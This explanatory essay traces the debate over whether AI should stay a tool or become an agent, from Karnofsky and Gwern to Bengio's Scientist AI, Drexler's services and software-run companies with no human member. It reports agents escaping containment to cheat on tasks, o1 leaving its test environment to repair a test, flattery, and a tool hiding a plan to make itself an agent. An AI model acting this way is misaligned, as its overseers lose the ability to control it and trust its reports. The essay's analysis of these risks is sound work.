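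The AI in this story only displayed text. If its designers score answers by how accurate the user's beliefs become, a self-fulfilling prediction gets the highest score. A useful lie may score higher than the truth if they instead measure how well things turn out for the user. Any program that decides what to tell a person and how to word it needs some standard for choosing, a difficulty Karnofsky's description avoids by treating the summary as a neutral printout.

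In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't follow the calculations inside Google Maps either, but its display gave him the information he needed. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to prove much about a machine with human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally needs a person's approval before it acts. A computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of directing a worker's movements through blinking lights on a bracelet. Software that makes suggestions seems typical because it is the part people see.

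### Unsafe as a tool, or unlikely to stay one

These exchanges contain two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that a tool can do harm while it is still a tool, by using dangerous methods to find its answer or by giving a misleading answer. Tallinn's worry about the planet's hardware and the story of the cheapest cure are both examples. The other objection is that people will turn the tool into an agent, as with Tallinn's master program. Yudkowsky's list of software that never asks permission supports this second objection.

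The risk that someone turns a tool into an agent is separate from the risk that the tool itself does harm. An owner could add a loop that acts on the outputs of even a perfectly honest and accurate predictor. If nobody could connect a predictor to anything, its predictions might still drive a patient to despair. Research into better predictors and clearer explanations could reduce the harm from tools themselves, but it wouldn't stop an owner from adding the loop. To address that risk, Karnofsky recommended security measures against people who launch unsafe agents.

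The case for voluntary release depends on the claim that people will turn tools into agents. Several readers made that claim in the 2012 discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One pointed to self-driving cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another, who owned a robot that cleaned the living room, argued that the technology for a tool AGI could also be used to build an agent, and that demand for agents wouldn't fall. Gwern later turned these remarks into a full economic argument.

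Unverifiable answers also make release more likely, since approval by someone who can't judge the plan adds delay and very little safety.

### What Karnofsky got right

The first general-purpose AI that large numbers of people used was a tool. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, wrote text and left the user to act on it. It could discuss law, cookery and programming without pursuing a project of its own, which showed that a surprising amount of general ability was possible without much agency. Karnofsky had also doubted that AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code until it was intelligent, and ChatGPT was not made that way.

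In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the games developer Toran Bruce Richards released such a master program, called Auto-GPT. It repeatedly prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 model for the next step, carried it out, and fed back the result. Thousands of people tried it within weeks and found that it often repeated steps without making progress. Tallinn had been right that someone would soon build the loop, but a trivial loop produced a poor agent. Developers had to train later models specifically for long tasks before systems such as Claude Code worked well. Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2011 that adding a master program was "probably though not definitely" enough.

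His claim that a tool has no motives has held up less well. He pictured code with separate steps for scoring and display, written by people who understood the algorithm. Modern models are networks that companies train on enormous amounts of human writing, and programmers cannot identify a separate scoring step in them. Training on people's ratings also rewards answers that please them, so a chatbot, unlike Google Maps, may flatter its user even if it takes no actions.

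### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, has revived the idea of a machine that predicts and doesn't act. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a machine, with $40 million from philanthropists. He has since found more reason to worry about AI agents. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and cooperated towards goals that nobody had set.

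In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design they call Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by outputting probabilities. They acknowledge that it resembles earlier proposals for oracles.

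A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory fits the data well and lower if it takes longer to write down. The probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* is then an average over the theories:

P(*Y* given *X*) = sum over all theories *T* of [weight of *T* × P(*Y* given *X*, if *T* is true)]

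For example, suppose a coding agent plans to install a software patch on a hospital's computers. Under one theory, with a weight of 90%, the patch has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown. Under another, with a weight of 10%, the patch conflicts with the backup system and the chance is 60%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%. If the hospital accepts no more than 5%, the patch is too risky. A program that used only the likelier theory would have put the risk at 1% and allowed the patch.

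There are too many theories to add up one by one, so a neural network would have to estimate the result. That brings back the worry that training might give the network motives. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose two precautions. First, before training, a separate process would rewrite most texts as records of who said what, such as "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The network would have to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat, so when asked about a fact, it should give its own estimate and not imitate what a person would say. Second, the network would learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody would adjust it, or choose between versions of it, because of the effects its answers had on the world.

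They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm beyond a set limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that make equally large errors, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With made-up values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance would be at most one in a million. The argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be small because a catastrophe would require many underestimates of risk that fit together, and that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for its effects. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number in a working system, and the process for rewriting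 the data is so far only a list of requirements.

### How it answers the objections of 2012

The most direct reply addresses the story of the cheapest cure. The predictor would treat its own answer as an event with consequences, and estimate what would happen after each possible answer. If a patient would die after the AI predicts death and recover after it predicts recovery, either forecast would come true, so accuracy can't decide between them. Ordinary code outside the predictor would choose by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm, or it could withhold the answer. In the 2025 version, the AI could instead forecast what would happen in an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist.

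When nobody can verify an answer, the system would have to list in ordinary language the statements its conclusion depends on, and give a probability for each. A false but convincing explanation would tend to produce probabilities that contradict one another, which the training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still contain knowledge it can't express in words, so this approach reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also leave people to define the harm the system should avoid, and admit that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the whole problem of AI safety.

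Tallinn's master program could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a user could do this by repeatedly asking the AI what an agent would do and using outside software to carry out the answers. Their 2026 guarantee covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse or agents that people build around it. They disagree with Karnofsky's belief that no reasonable person would be tempted to build such agents. They expect competition between companies and between countries to favour systems with more autonomy, and think that only global coordination can stop this. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer machine already offers many of the benefits.

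Others would keep agents but restrict their abilities. The 2025 paper suggests that an agent with a narrow job, such as driving a car, might be safe enough if it knows little about anything else. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued the same year for "Tool AI", meaning systems that do not combine all three of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. His definition is looser than Karnofsky's because it permits some software that acts.

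Because Bengio expects people to build agents anyway, he also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the risk of harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. A machine would then approve each step instead of a person. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor's forecasts alone.

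No guardrail of this kind can be perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the labelling program on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the label is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". The proof doesn't show how often a good test would fail on agents that people actually build. A guardrail that examines each action, rather than only the agent as a whole, also has another chance to catch the dangerous request when the agent makes it.

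Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so an owner would have to pay for two advanced systems and wait for both. An owner whose rivals run their agents unchecked may see the guardrail as an expense to cut, as they might a human reviewer. But software can check actions far faster than a person can, as the classifier in Claude Code does. Owners with competitors are more likely to keep a guardrail if it lets their agents do more work.

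## The 2016 argument that tools are pushed to become agents

Bengio designed his guardrail for a world in which people build agents whatever the risk. Gwern's 2016 essay gives the fullest argument for expecting such a world. The essay was partly a reply to Karnofsky's proposal that an AGI should only display options, as Google Maps does. Gwern gave two reasons why people would abandon such tools. Agents get more done, so their owners outcompete the owners of tools. Agents also learn better, so the best tools would end up less intelligent than the best agents.

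The essay's title, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is a figure of speech. The pressure to turn tools into agents comes mostly from owners and customers, who care more about the result than the advice. A driver uses Google Maps to reach her destination, and she would happily skip the driving.

### What a human reviewer costs as software speeds up

The economic reason depends on Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 pointed out the limits of using many processors at once. The law applies to any job in which one part gets faster and another doesn't.

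Call the time for the whole job 1, and let *h* be the share that a human reviewer takes. The software takes the remaining 1 − *h*. If the software becomes *s* times faster, the job takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* gets, (1 − *h*)/*s* can only shrink towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/*h*.

In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision. Suppose a decision takes six seconds, three for the program and three for the person. A program ten times faster cuts the total to 3.3 seconds, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to three, so faster software alone can at most double the firm's trading speed.

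The result depends heavily on the person's share of the time:

| Person's share of the time | Most that faster software can gain if the person stays | Gain from removing the person, with the same software |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 10 times |

A firm in the top row has little reason to remove its reviewer, but it will leave that row as its software gets faster. Take an insurer whose software spends 90 minutes on a claim before a clerk spends ten minutes checking it. Removing the clerk would make the process 1.11 times as fast. If new software does its part in nine minutes, the clerk accounts for 10 of the 19 minutes, and removing her would more than double the speed. If the software's part falls to 54 seconds, removing her would make the process 12 times as fast. The clerk works as well as before, but her check takes up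 a larger share of the total time with each improvement in the software's speed.

This calculation is about the delay on a single job. An insurer with too many claims can hire ten clerks, who will check ten claims in the time that one clerk checks one. Hiring more clerks lets the office handle more claims, but each claimant still waits ten minutes for the check, which hardly matters to somebody who expects to wait a week. A trading firm can't solve its problem by hiring more people because it loses the trade if a single decision comes late. So the law gives a strong reason to remove people where each decision is urgent, while elsewhere the concern is mainly the cost of their wages.

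### When a human partner starts to lose games

A reviewer might be worth the delay if she catches mistakes, but Gwern argued that she contributes less as the software improves and can end up making the results worse.

The example is advanced chess, which the world champion Garry Kasparov helped to launch in 1998 and in which a person and a chess program play as a team. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Over the next few years, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and won by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People were then useful mainly before the game, when they looked for new opening moves and prepared the program's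 opening library.

Chess is an unusually good case for removing the human. Both players agree on what counts as winning, the whole position is visible, and a program can practise on as many games as its owner can pay for. In a company, the person who approves a decision may also be the one who knows what the company is trying to achieve, and a program's skill at finding good moves can't replace that knowledge. Still, chess shows that a human and a machine together are not necessarily better than the machine alone, contrary to what many people had assumed.

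Gwern extended the point to airliners, where human error causes most accidents, and doubted whether pilots still make flying safer on balance. Accident statistics can't resolve that question. If pilots rescue 990 of 1,000 flights after an equipment fault and mishandle the other ten, the statistics will include the ten crashes caused by pilots but not the 990 rescues.

Gwern allowed that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, as could fear that many systems would fail together, for instance if somebody hacked a whole fleet of drones. But the pressure to adopt agents would always be there, so people would prefer them unless they were considerably worse than tools. The prediction is hard to refute in this form, since anyone can claim that an agent is about to replace a tool that has survived for 30 years.

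### Why acting might make a system more intelligent

By Gwern's economic argument, a society that kept its AI systems as tools would have to accept slower service. Gwern also argued that the systems would be less intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments learns more from the same effort.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 200 tests before the gap between the hottest success and the coolest failure averages one degree. A system that picks its own tests would try 50 degrees first, then 75 if the glue held or 25 if it failed, and keep halving the range. It needs only seven tests to get the gap below one degree, because 100/2⁷ is about 0.8. To narrow the gap to a tenth of a degree, the first system needs about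 2,000 tests and the second needs ten. Gwern cited theoretical results with this pattern, in which the number of random examples grows in proportion to the accuracy required and the number of chosen examples grows only with its logarithm.

The essay describes similar choices at every level of a neural network's work. A network can learn which parts of its input to focus on, a technique called attention, and how long to work on a hard question. During training, a program can select the most instructive examples or try out different designs for the network. At the outermost level, a system can act and observe the results. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

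A system that only studies human records can also fail badly in situations those records don't cover. Go has a pattern called a ladder, and good players almost never play out a losing one, because doing so is such a poor strategy. Programs that had learned only from human games could respond badly to ladders as a result. Gwern concluded that a tool might be safe in that it takes no actions, but still be dangerous because it becomes stupid as soon as the situation is unfamiliar.

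This argument's weak point is its broad use of "action", which covers both choosing which words of a sentence to focus on and sending money to a stranger. Karnofsky's tool could do the first and still be a tool. The engineer could quickly approve all seven glue tests and get nearly the full benefit of a system that chooses its own experiments. Nobody could approve each move in AlphaGo's practice games, but those took place inside a computer, and the finished program could suggest moves to a human player. Much of the evidence therefore supports letting systems act freely during training, but not necessarily in the world.

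Gwern's answer was that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings, and that the more of those surroundings it can model and control, the more it can do. Gwern later added YouTube to the essay as an example. Its recommendation program used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers then used reinforcement learning to make the program take account of the later effects of its recommendations. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to favor choices that earn a high score. One of the engineers said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the program could "lead the users toward a different state". The improvement came from influencing viewers, though they might not consider it an improvement.

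Gwern argued that Google Maps itself had become a "secret agent" in this way. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google presumably tests variations on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue. A route that is quickest for each driver can slow everyone down when thousands take it. The map can become an agent without anyone at Google deciding to make it one.

### The proof that an agent can always decline to act

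Gwern also gave a short proof that an agent can match or beat any tool, and called it trivial. Let *T* be the set of all the ways a tool can behave, which consist of calculating and displaying answers. Let *A* be the set of all the ways an agent can behave. An agent can calculate and display answers too, so *A* contains everything in *T* and more besides. If *V* measures how good a behaviour is, then

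highest *V* in *A* ≥ highest *V* in *T*

Where acting doesn't help, the agent can refrain and do as well as the tool. Where acting helps, it can do better.

Gwern stated two assumptions, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and that it operates long enough for its later gains to make up for its early experiments. Gwern also acknowledged that someone might accept the proof and still think the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent.

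The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Owners have to use whatever their training methods produce, and a larger set of behaviours is harder to search. Gwern noted that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but predicted that better hardware would make these drawbacks matter less over time.

The assumption about early experiments also rules out some important cases, such as a program that learns which drug doses are lethal by trying them on patients. Unlike losing a million practice games, those experiments do harm that no later success can make up for.

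Mistakes can reverse the result even after training. Suppose a pricing tool adds £100 to a shop's daily profits, and an agent that changes the prices itself would add £120. If the agent makes a £10,000 mistake on one day in 200, its mistakes cost £50 a day on average, leaving £70. An agent that could recognise when to leave the decision to the shopkeeper would avoid the loss, but the proof assumes this skill.

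Finally, a program that can't act reassures other people more than one that can act but chooses not to. A customer might show her bank statements to a program that can't move money but withhold them from one that can. The tool's owner then gets data that the agent's owner doesn't, which is a competitive advantage.

### A tool that recommends its own release

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to markets. In *Tools want to become agents*, a short post prompted by a discussion with his colleague Daniel Dewey, he imagined asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its user controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing the user owns. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to "turn me into an agent AI with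 that goal".

The plan could also be less direct, such as a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The tool might also conceal this part of the plan, depending on how its designers had programmed its preferences.

One reader objected that a tool could be given a finite instruction, such as to do a task and then stop. Armstrong replied that the tool could still suggest a plan that makes it an agent before it stops. Another reader asked how well the argument applied to real systems. Armstrong thought it was certainly true in a toy example with one clear tool and one clear agent, but agreed that applying it to the real world was a much longer project.

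The argument applies best to large, open-ended goals. Somebody who asks for the quickest way to the airport needs only a route, and building an autonomous agent would be far too expensive. But if a user asks how to run a chain of 500 shops more cheaply, the tool might well recommend letting software do it, as a human consultant might. The user can still refuse, so this is also a way people could choose to give AI autonomy, though the idea would come from the tool.

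A third reader worried about how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", which may be the more practical concern.

### Drexler's alternative: many services with limited jobs

The engineer Eric Drexler, who worked at the same institute as Armstrong, accepted that people would automate nearly everything but denied that this required a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a limited job, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft. Together they could do anything an AGI could, including developing new services.

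Drexler argued that customers want specific services, such as having a car driven or a patient treated, and that no one service needs every ability at once. Some services would be agents, because a self-driving car has to act, but their tasks would be bounded. He thought military and economic competition would favour good services without giving anyone a compelling reason to build a single system with open-ended goals.

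Drexler also separated three ways people supervise a process. Participation means acting inside it, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting its objectives and judging the results, and monitoring means watching for trouble so that somebody can intervene. Only participation adds to *h* in Amdahl's formula. A company could therefore remove the person who approves each step and keep the people who set the goals and watch the process, without slowing it down. He made this point about basic AI research, which he thought needn't affect the outside world directly. That assumption looks less safe now that agents have escaped containment, as they did in 2026 to cheat on their tasks.

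Drexler agreed with Gwern that machines will choose the actions for missiles and trading because people are too slow. But he expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, which take longer and matter more. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a list of excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Even a very fast response can follow a plan that people made slowly. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike.

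Drexler's leader keeps her authority, but the advice she receives can still be manipulative. As a partial remedy, Drexler proposed that designers score each plan as though the user had already accepted it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 points and the user has a 50% chance of accepting it, while plan B is worth 8 points and has a 90% chance. If designers score advice by its expected effect on the world, A gets 5 and B gets 7.2, and the adviser can raise either score by being more persuasive. If they assume acceptance, A gets 10 and B gets 8, and persuasion adds nothing. Drexler's method would remove a tool's incentive to hide Armstrong's plan, but that plan could still get the highest score. Drexler also warned that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may beat the most accurate.

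Later events damaged part of his case. He expected broad ability to come from combining specialized components, but companies soon built single language models that could translate, write code and answer medical questions, which made a general agent much easier to build than he had supposed. He had already conceded that there was no clear boundary between services and agents, and that somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others prevented it.

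The more durable part of Drexler's reply is that people can let an AI act on some decisions and not others. A firm can let a program reorder paper clips but require a signature for a new factory. Gwern's economic argument then applies to each permission separately, and it is strong where waiting does a lot of harm and mistakes do little. Gwern expected one permission to lead to the next, and wrote in the essay's summary that agents "want more agency".

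### Prediction without action

Language models tested the argument about intelligence. Companies first train them to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous fixed collection of writing. The model doesn't choose what it reads, and it doesn't run experiments. More data and larger networks helped enormously, although Gwern had written that a tool gives its best guess from a fixed set of data and that gathering more data probably wouldn't help much. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, prediction had produced the most generally capable AI that anyone had built.

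The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared language models to forklifts in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thought a language model could add intelligence to a person or a program in the same way. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a system such as GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and described the further training that made it a useful chatbot as a light "adapter". A developer who wants trillions of training steps can't get them by letting a system act and waiting for each result, so most of the training would have to be prediction.

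Barak disagreed about where agents' intelligence would come from, though he didn't deny that people would build agents or that they would be useful. He expected that if most of that intelligence came from a predictor anyone could build on, many agents with competing aims would be more likely than a single dominant one.

This is a good reply to Gwern's argument about intelligence, but it strengthens the economic argument, because a thin layer of agency is easy to add. One commenter on Barak's post likewise wrote that a predictor can very easily be turned into an agent and that there is competitive pressure to do so.

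Gwern's defence was that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate agents, because people are agents. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already imitate one convincingly. Gwern counted imitation as a form of reinforcement learning, which stretches the term so far that almost any successful system would confirm the theory. It is more convincing to argue only that the model didn't need to run experiments because the people who wrote its training data had already run them. The model would then have trouble going beyond what people had written down, and practice should start to matter at that point.

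### From chatbots to agents that spend money

Learning through practice did start to matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Other companies soon did the same. By July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was describing the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as comparable in scale to the original training.

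As with AlphaGo, imitation came first and practice followed. Gwern was wrong about how far imitation alone could go but largely right about what would come next. However, reinforcement learning also produced better tools. For example, a model that has practised on thousands of mathematics problems can still just display a proof and stop.

Developers meanwhile connected their models to search engines, web browsers and programs that run code. These tools help the models both answer questions and take actions. With a browser, for example, a chatbot can look up today's exchange rate, and it can also fill in a shop's returns form.

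AI companies were open about wanting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Yudkowsky and Soares said the companies wanted agents because users wanted them and investors were excited about them. They added that training a model to be effective makes it more driven, whether or not its developers intend this. As evidence, they described OpenAI's o1 model getting out of its test environment to repair a broken test. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it is what one would expect from a system scored on finishing tasks.

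Agents for ordinary consumers arrived in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse. According to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse can email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026) reported that it can also make payments through other apps. Three weeks later OpenAI introduced Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app.

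Dots have broad permission to act, but users decide which accounts they can reach and must approve some actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that American subscribers must also approve purchases that a Dot makes through ChatGPT's Wallet.

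A Dot counts as an agent under the 2012 definitions when it searches, but as a tool when it pays. Its permissions are also growing. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots became able to sign in to websites with stored passwords in December 2026. OpenAI also plans to give them their own email addresses.

### How much of this was competition

Under Gwern's economic argument, competition between companies would explain why chatbots became agents. Another explanation is that the models became good enough to work as agents, and that even a company with no competitors would have sold agents to customers who wanted them.

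The failure of Auto-GPT in 2023 is evidence that capability matters. Many people wanted an agent and AI companies were already competing fiercely, but Auto-GPT didn't work well enough to be worth using.

It probably affected how soon a good one appeared. Companies chose to train their models for long tasks, at great expense, partly because customers and investors might otherwise have gone elsewhere. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse, which is too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. Both companies must have been working on agents for some time, though each had a reason not to launch long after the other.

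In December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented the decision as part of a contest with Meta and a startup called Instinct, while OpenAI attributed it to efficiency. A month earlier, the head of OpenAI's consumer business had said that wider access would require a breakthrough in computing costs. The company then began sending some tasks to cheaper models and reported that one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If a typical user's Dot had cost $70 a month to run (an invented figure), it would now cost $10, which a $20 subscription can cover.

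Lower costs explain how OpenAI could make the offer, but not why it passed the saving on to subscribers at no extra charge when, as Forlini noted, it reportedly expected to burn through $45 billion that year. Rivalry with Meta is a plausible reason, although a company without rivals might also have cut the price to attract more customers.

In early December 2026, purchases through Wallet still required approval, despite competition and better models. Amdahl's law suggests one reason. If a Dot spends an hour looking for a cheaper television and its owner spends ten seconds approving the purchase, the approval takes about 0.3% of the total time. Removing it would save almost no time, while a mistaken purchase could cost hundreds of dollars.

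That calculation will change if agents become faster or start to make many small purchases. Someone who has to approve 50 purchases a day would have much the same reason to turn off approvals as the programmers who stopped reading Claude Code's prompts.

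## The company with no human in charge: the argument from market competition

A shopper who lets an agent buy things without asking still owns the account and can close it. American company law arguably lets someone go further and set up a business that is run by software and has no owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described the method in 2014. Sotala later used it in his argument that competition would put AI in charge of companies.

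### A company without members

Software can't own a bank account or sign a lease, because the law treats it as property. A limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business, can do both. Its owners, called members, normally risk only the money they put in, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, an essay first published in 2015, Bayern (2016) pointed out that such a contract can give legal force to whatever an algorithm decides.

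The method has four steps, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restated:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular computer system determines.
3. The founder transfers the computer, and any rights in the software, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

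The software can be simple. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) quotes Bayern's example of a program that runs a chain of Bitcoin vending machines. The program hires someone to install or restock a machine, checks that they have done the work and then pays them. It would also need a way to get a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

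Customers can still sue such a company, regulators can fine it, and the state can dissolve it. But nobody inside the company has the right to overrule or replace the software.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued against the scheme in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), and Bayern later answered his objections one by one. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer thinks an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also expected courts to reject the whole scheme as absurd.

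Bayern replied that a definition does not determine when a company ends. Virginia, for example, lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs. This can take years, and Bayern thought an algorithm could control the company during that time too.

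LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also found the claim about memberless companies questionable. But he accepted a variant in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. This leaves each company with one member, as the law requires, but no human members.

Bayern also described a version in which the company has human members who can't change it. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder also pays 20 of them to promise to always vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software stays in charge.

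He also doubted that a judge would get to consider the question in time. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot is behind the company. A judge who declared the company invalid would have to decide who gets the house and who gets the money. The neighbours might not even have a right to sue.

The simple version depends on a reading of the statutes that two other specialists doubt. The variants are safer because they satisfy the requirement to have members, but a court could still refuse to enforce an arrangement it considered a sham.

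### Choosing a friendlier jurisdiction

A founder who wants a company with no human in charge needs only one place that permits it. Courts normally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the place where it is registered, so a company formed in a permissive state can do business in a strict one. In a post for an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) concluded that preventing autonomous companies would take a fundamental overhaul of business law.

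LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States: Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and the free-trade zone in Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. All eight require a company to have owners but allow those owners to be other companies. Only the United Kingdom and Switzerland clearly prohibit two companies from owning each other. A founder in either country could try a longer chain of owners through several countries, or hire a person to hold the shares and follow the software's instructions.

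Six of the eight require at least one human representative or director. LoPucki thought that in most of them this person could be a hired agent who signs documents and whom the software could replace at will. Switzerland gives a company's human managers duties that nobody can take away, and China gives a company's supervisor a three-year term. In the United Kingdom, two directors that are themselves companies could outvote the human one.

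LoPucki expected governments to do little about companies with no human in charge, because governments earn money by registering companies. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue that way in 2004. He also thought a bill requiring American companies to identify the people who control them had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so his pessimism was largely justified.

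Reyes (2021) describes several states that changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely by code. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws in Idaho and Utah against legal personhood for AI. These laws may not affect Bayern's method, though, because the legal person is the company, not the software.

Large corporations are harder to take over in this way. American corporate law requires human directors, and investors in a listed company expect to know who the directors are. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* recommends keeping that rule for corporations, whose failures harm society more, and allowing AI managers only in private firms of other types. An AI could still run a listed corporation if the human directors followed all its advice, as they do in Sotala's scenario of the corporate adviser.

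### Why most owners would stay

Bayern's last step makes little commercial sense. A founder who withdraws from a profitable company gives up its profits and the right to sell it. The operating agreement could direct the company to pay the founder anyway, but a founder who remains a member gets the same money and can also replace the software if it fails. Competition gives an owner a reason to stop interfering in daily decisions, because interfering takes time and wages, but keeping the right to interfere costs almost nothing.

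The people with a reason to withdraw mostly want something other than profit. LoPucki mentioned philanthropists who don't trust a charity to follow their instructions after they die, and terrorists who want a machine that can raise money without them. He feared that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply to Bayern from the viewpoint of Swiss law, Häusermann expected more demand for companies that serve human aims, such as profit or charity, than for companies with no human beneficiaries.

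So the argument from competition requires only that ordinary owners let software make more and more of the decisions, which can happen without Bayern's construction. This scenario is easier to believe than Bayern's, and less alarming because the owners can still change their minds.

### How control would spread through a market

Sotala suggested in 2018 that an AI's creators might put it in charge of a major corporation and let it use the corporation's resources as it liked. He expected most firms to hand over control gradually. A firm can give an existing system more to do or upgrade it to do something new, and the two often happen together.

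A wholesaler might use software to order stock. An upgrade lets the software set prices too, because prices affect how much stock the firm needs. The next version also negotiates with suppliers. Each upgrade makes the software more capable and leaves fewer people involved, but the owner never decides to put an AI in charge of the company.

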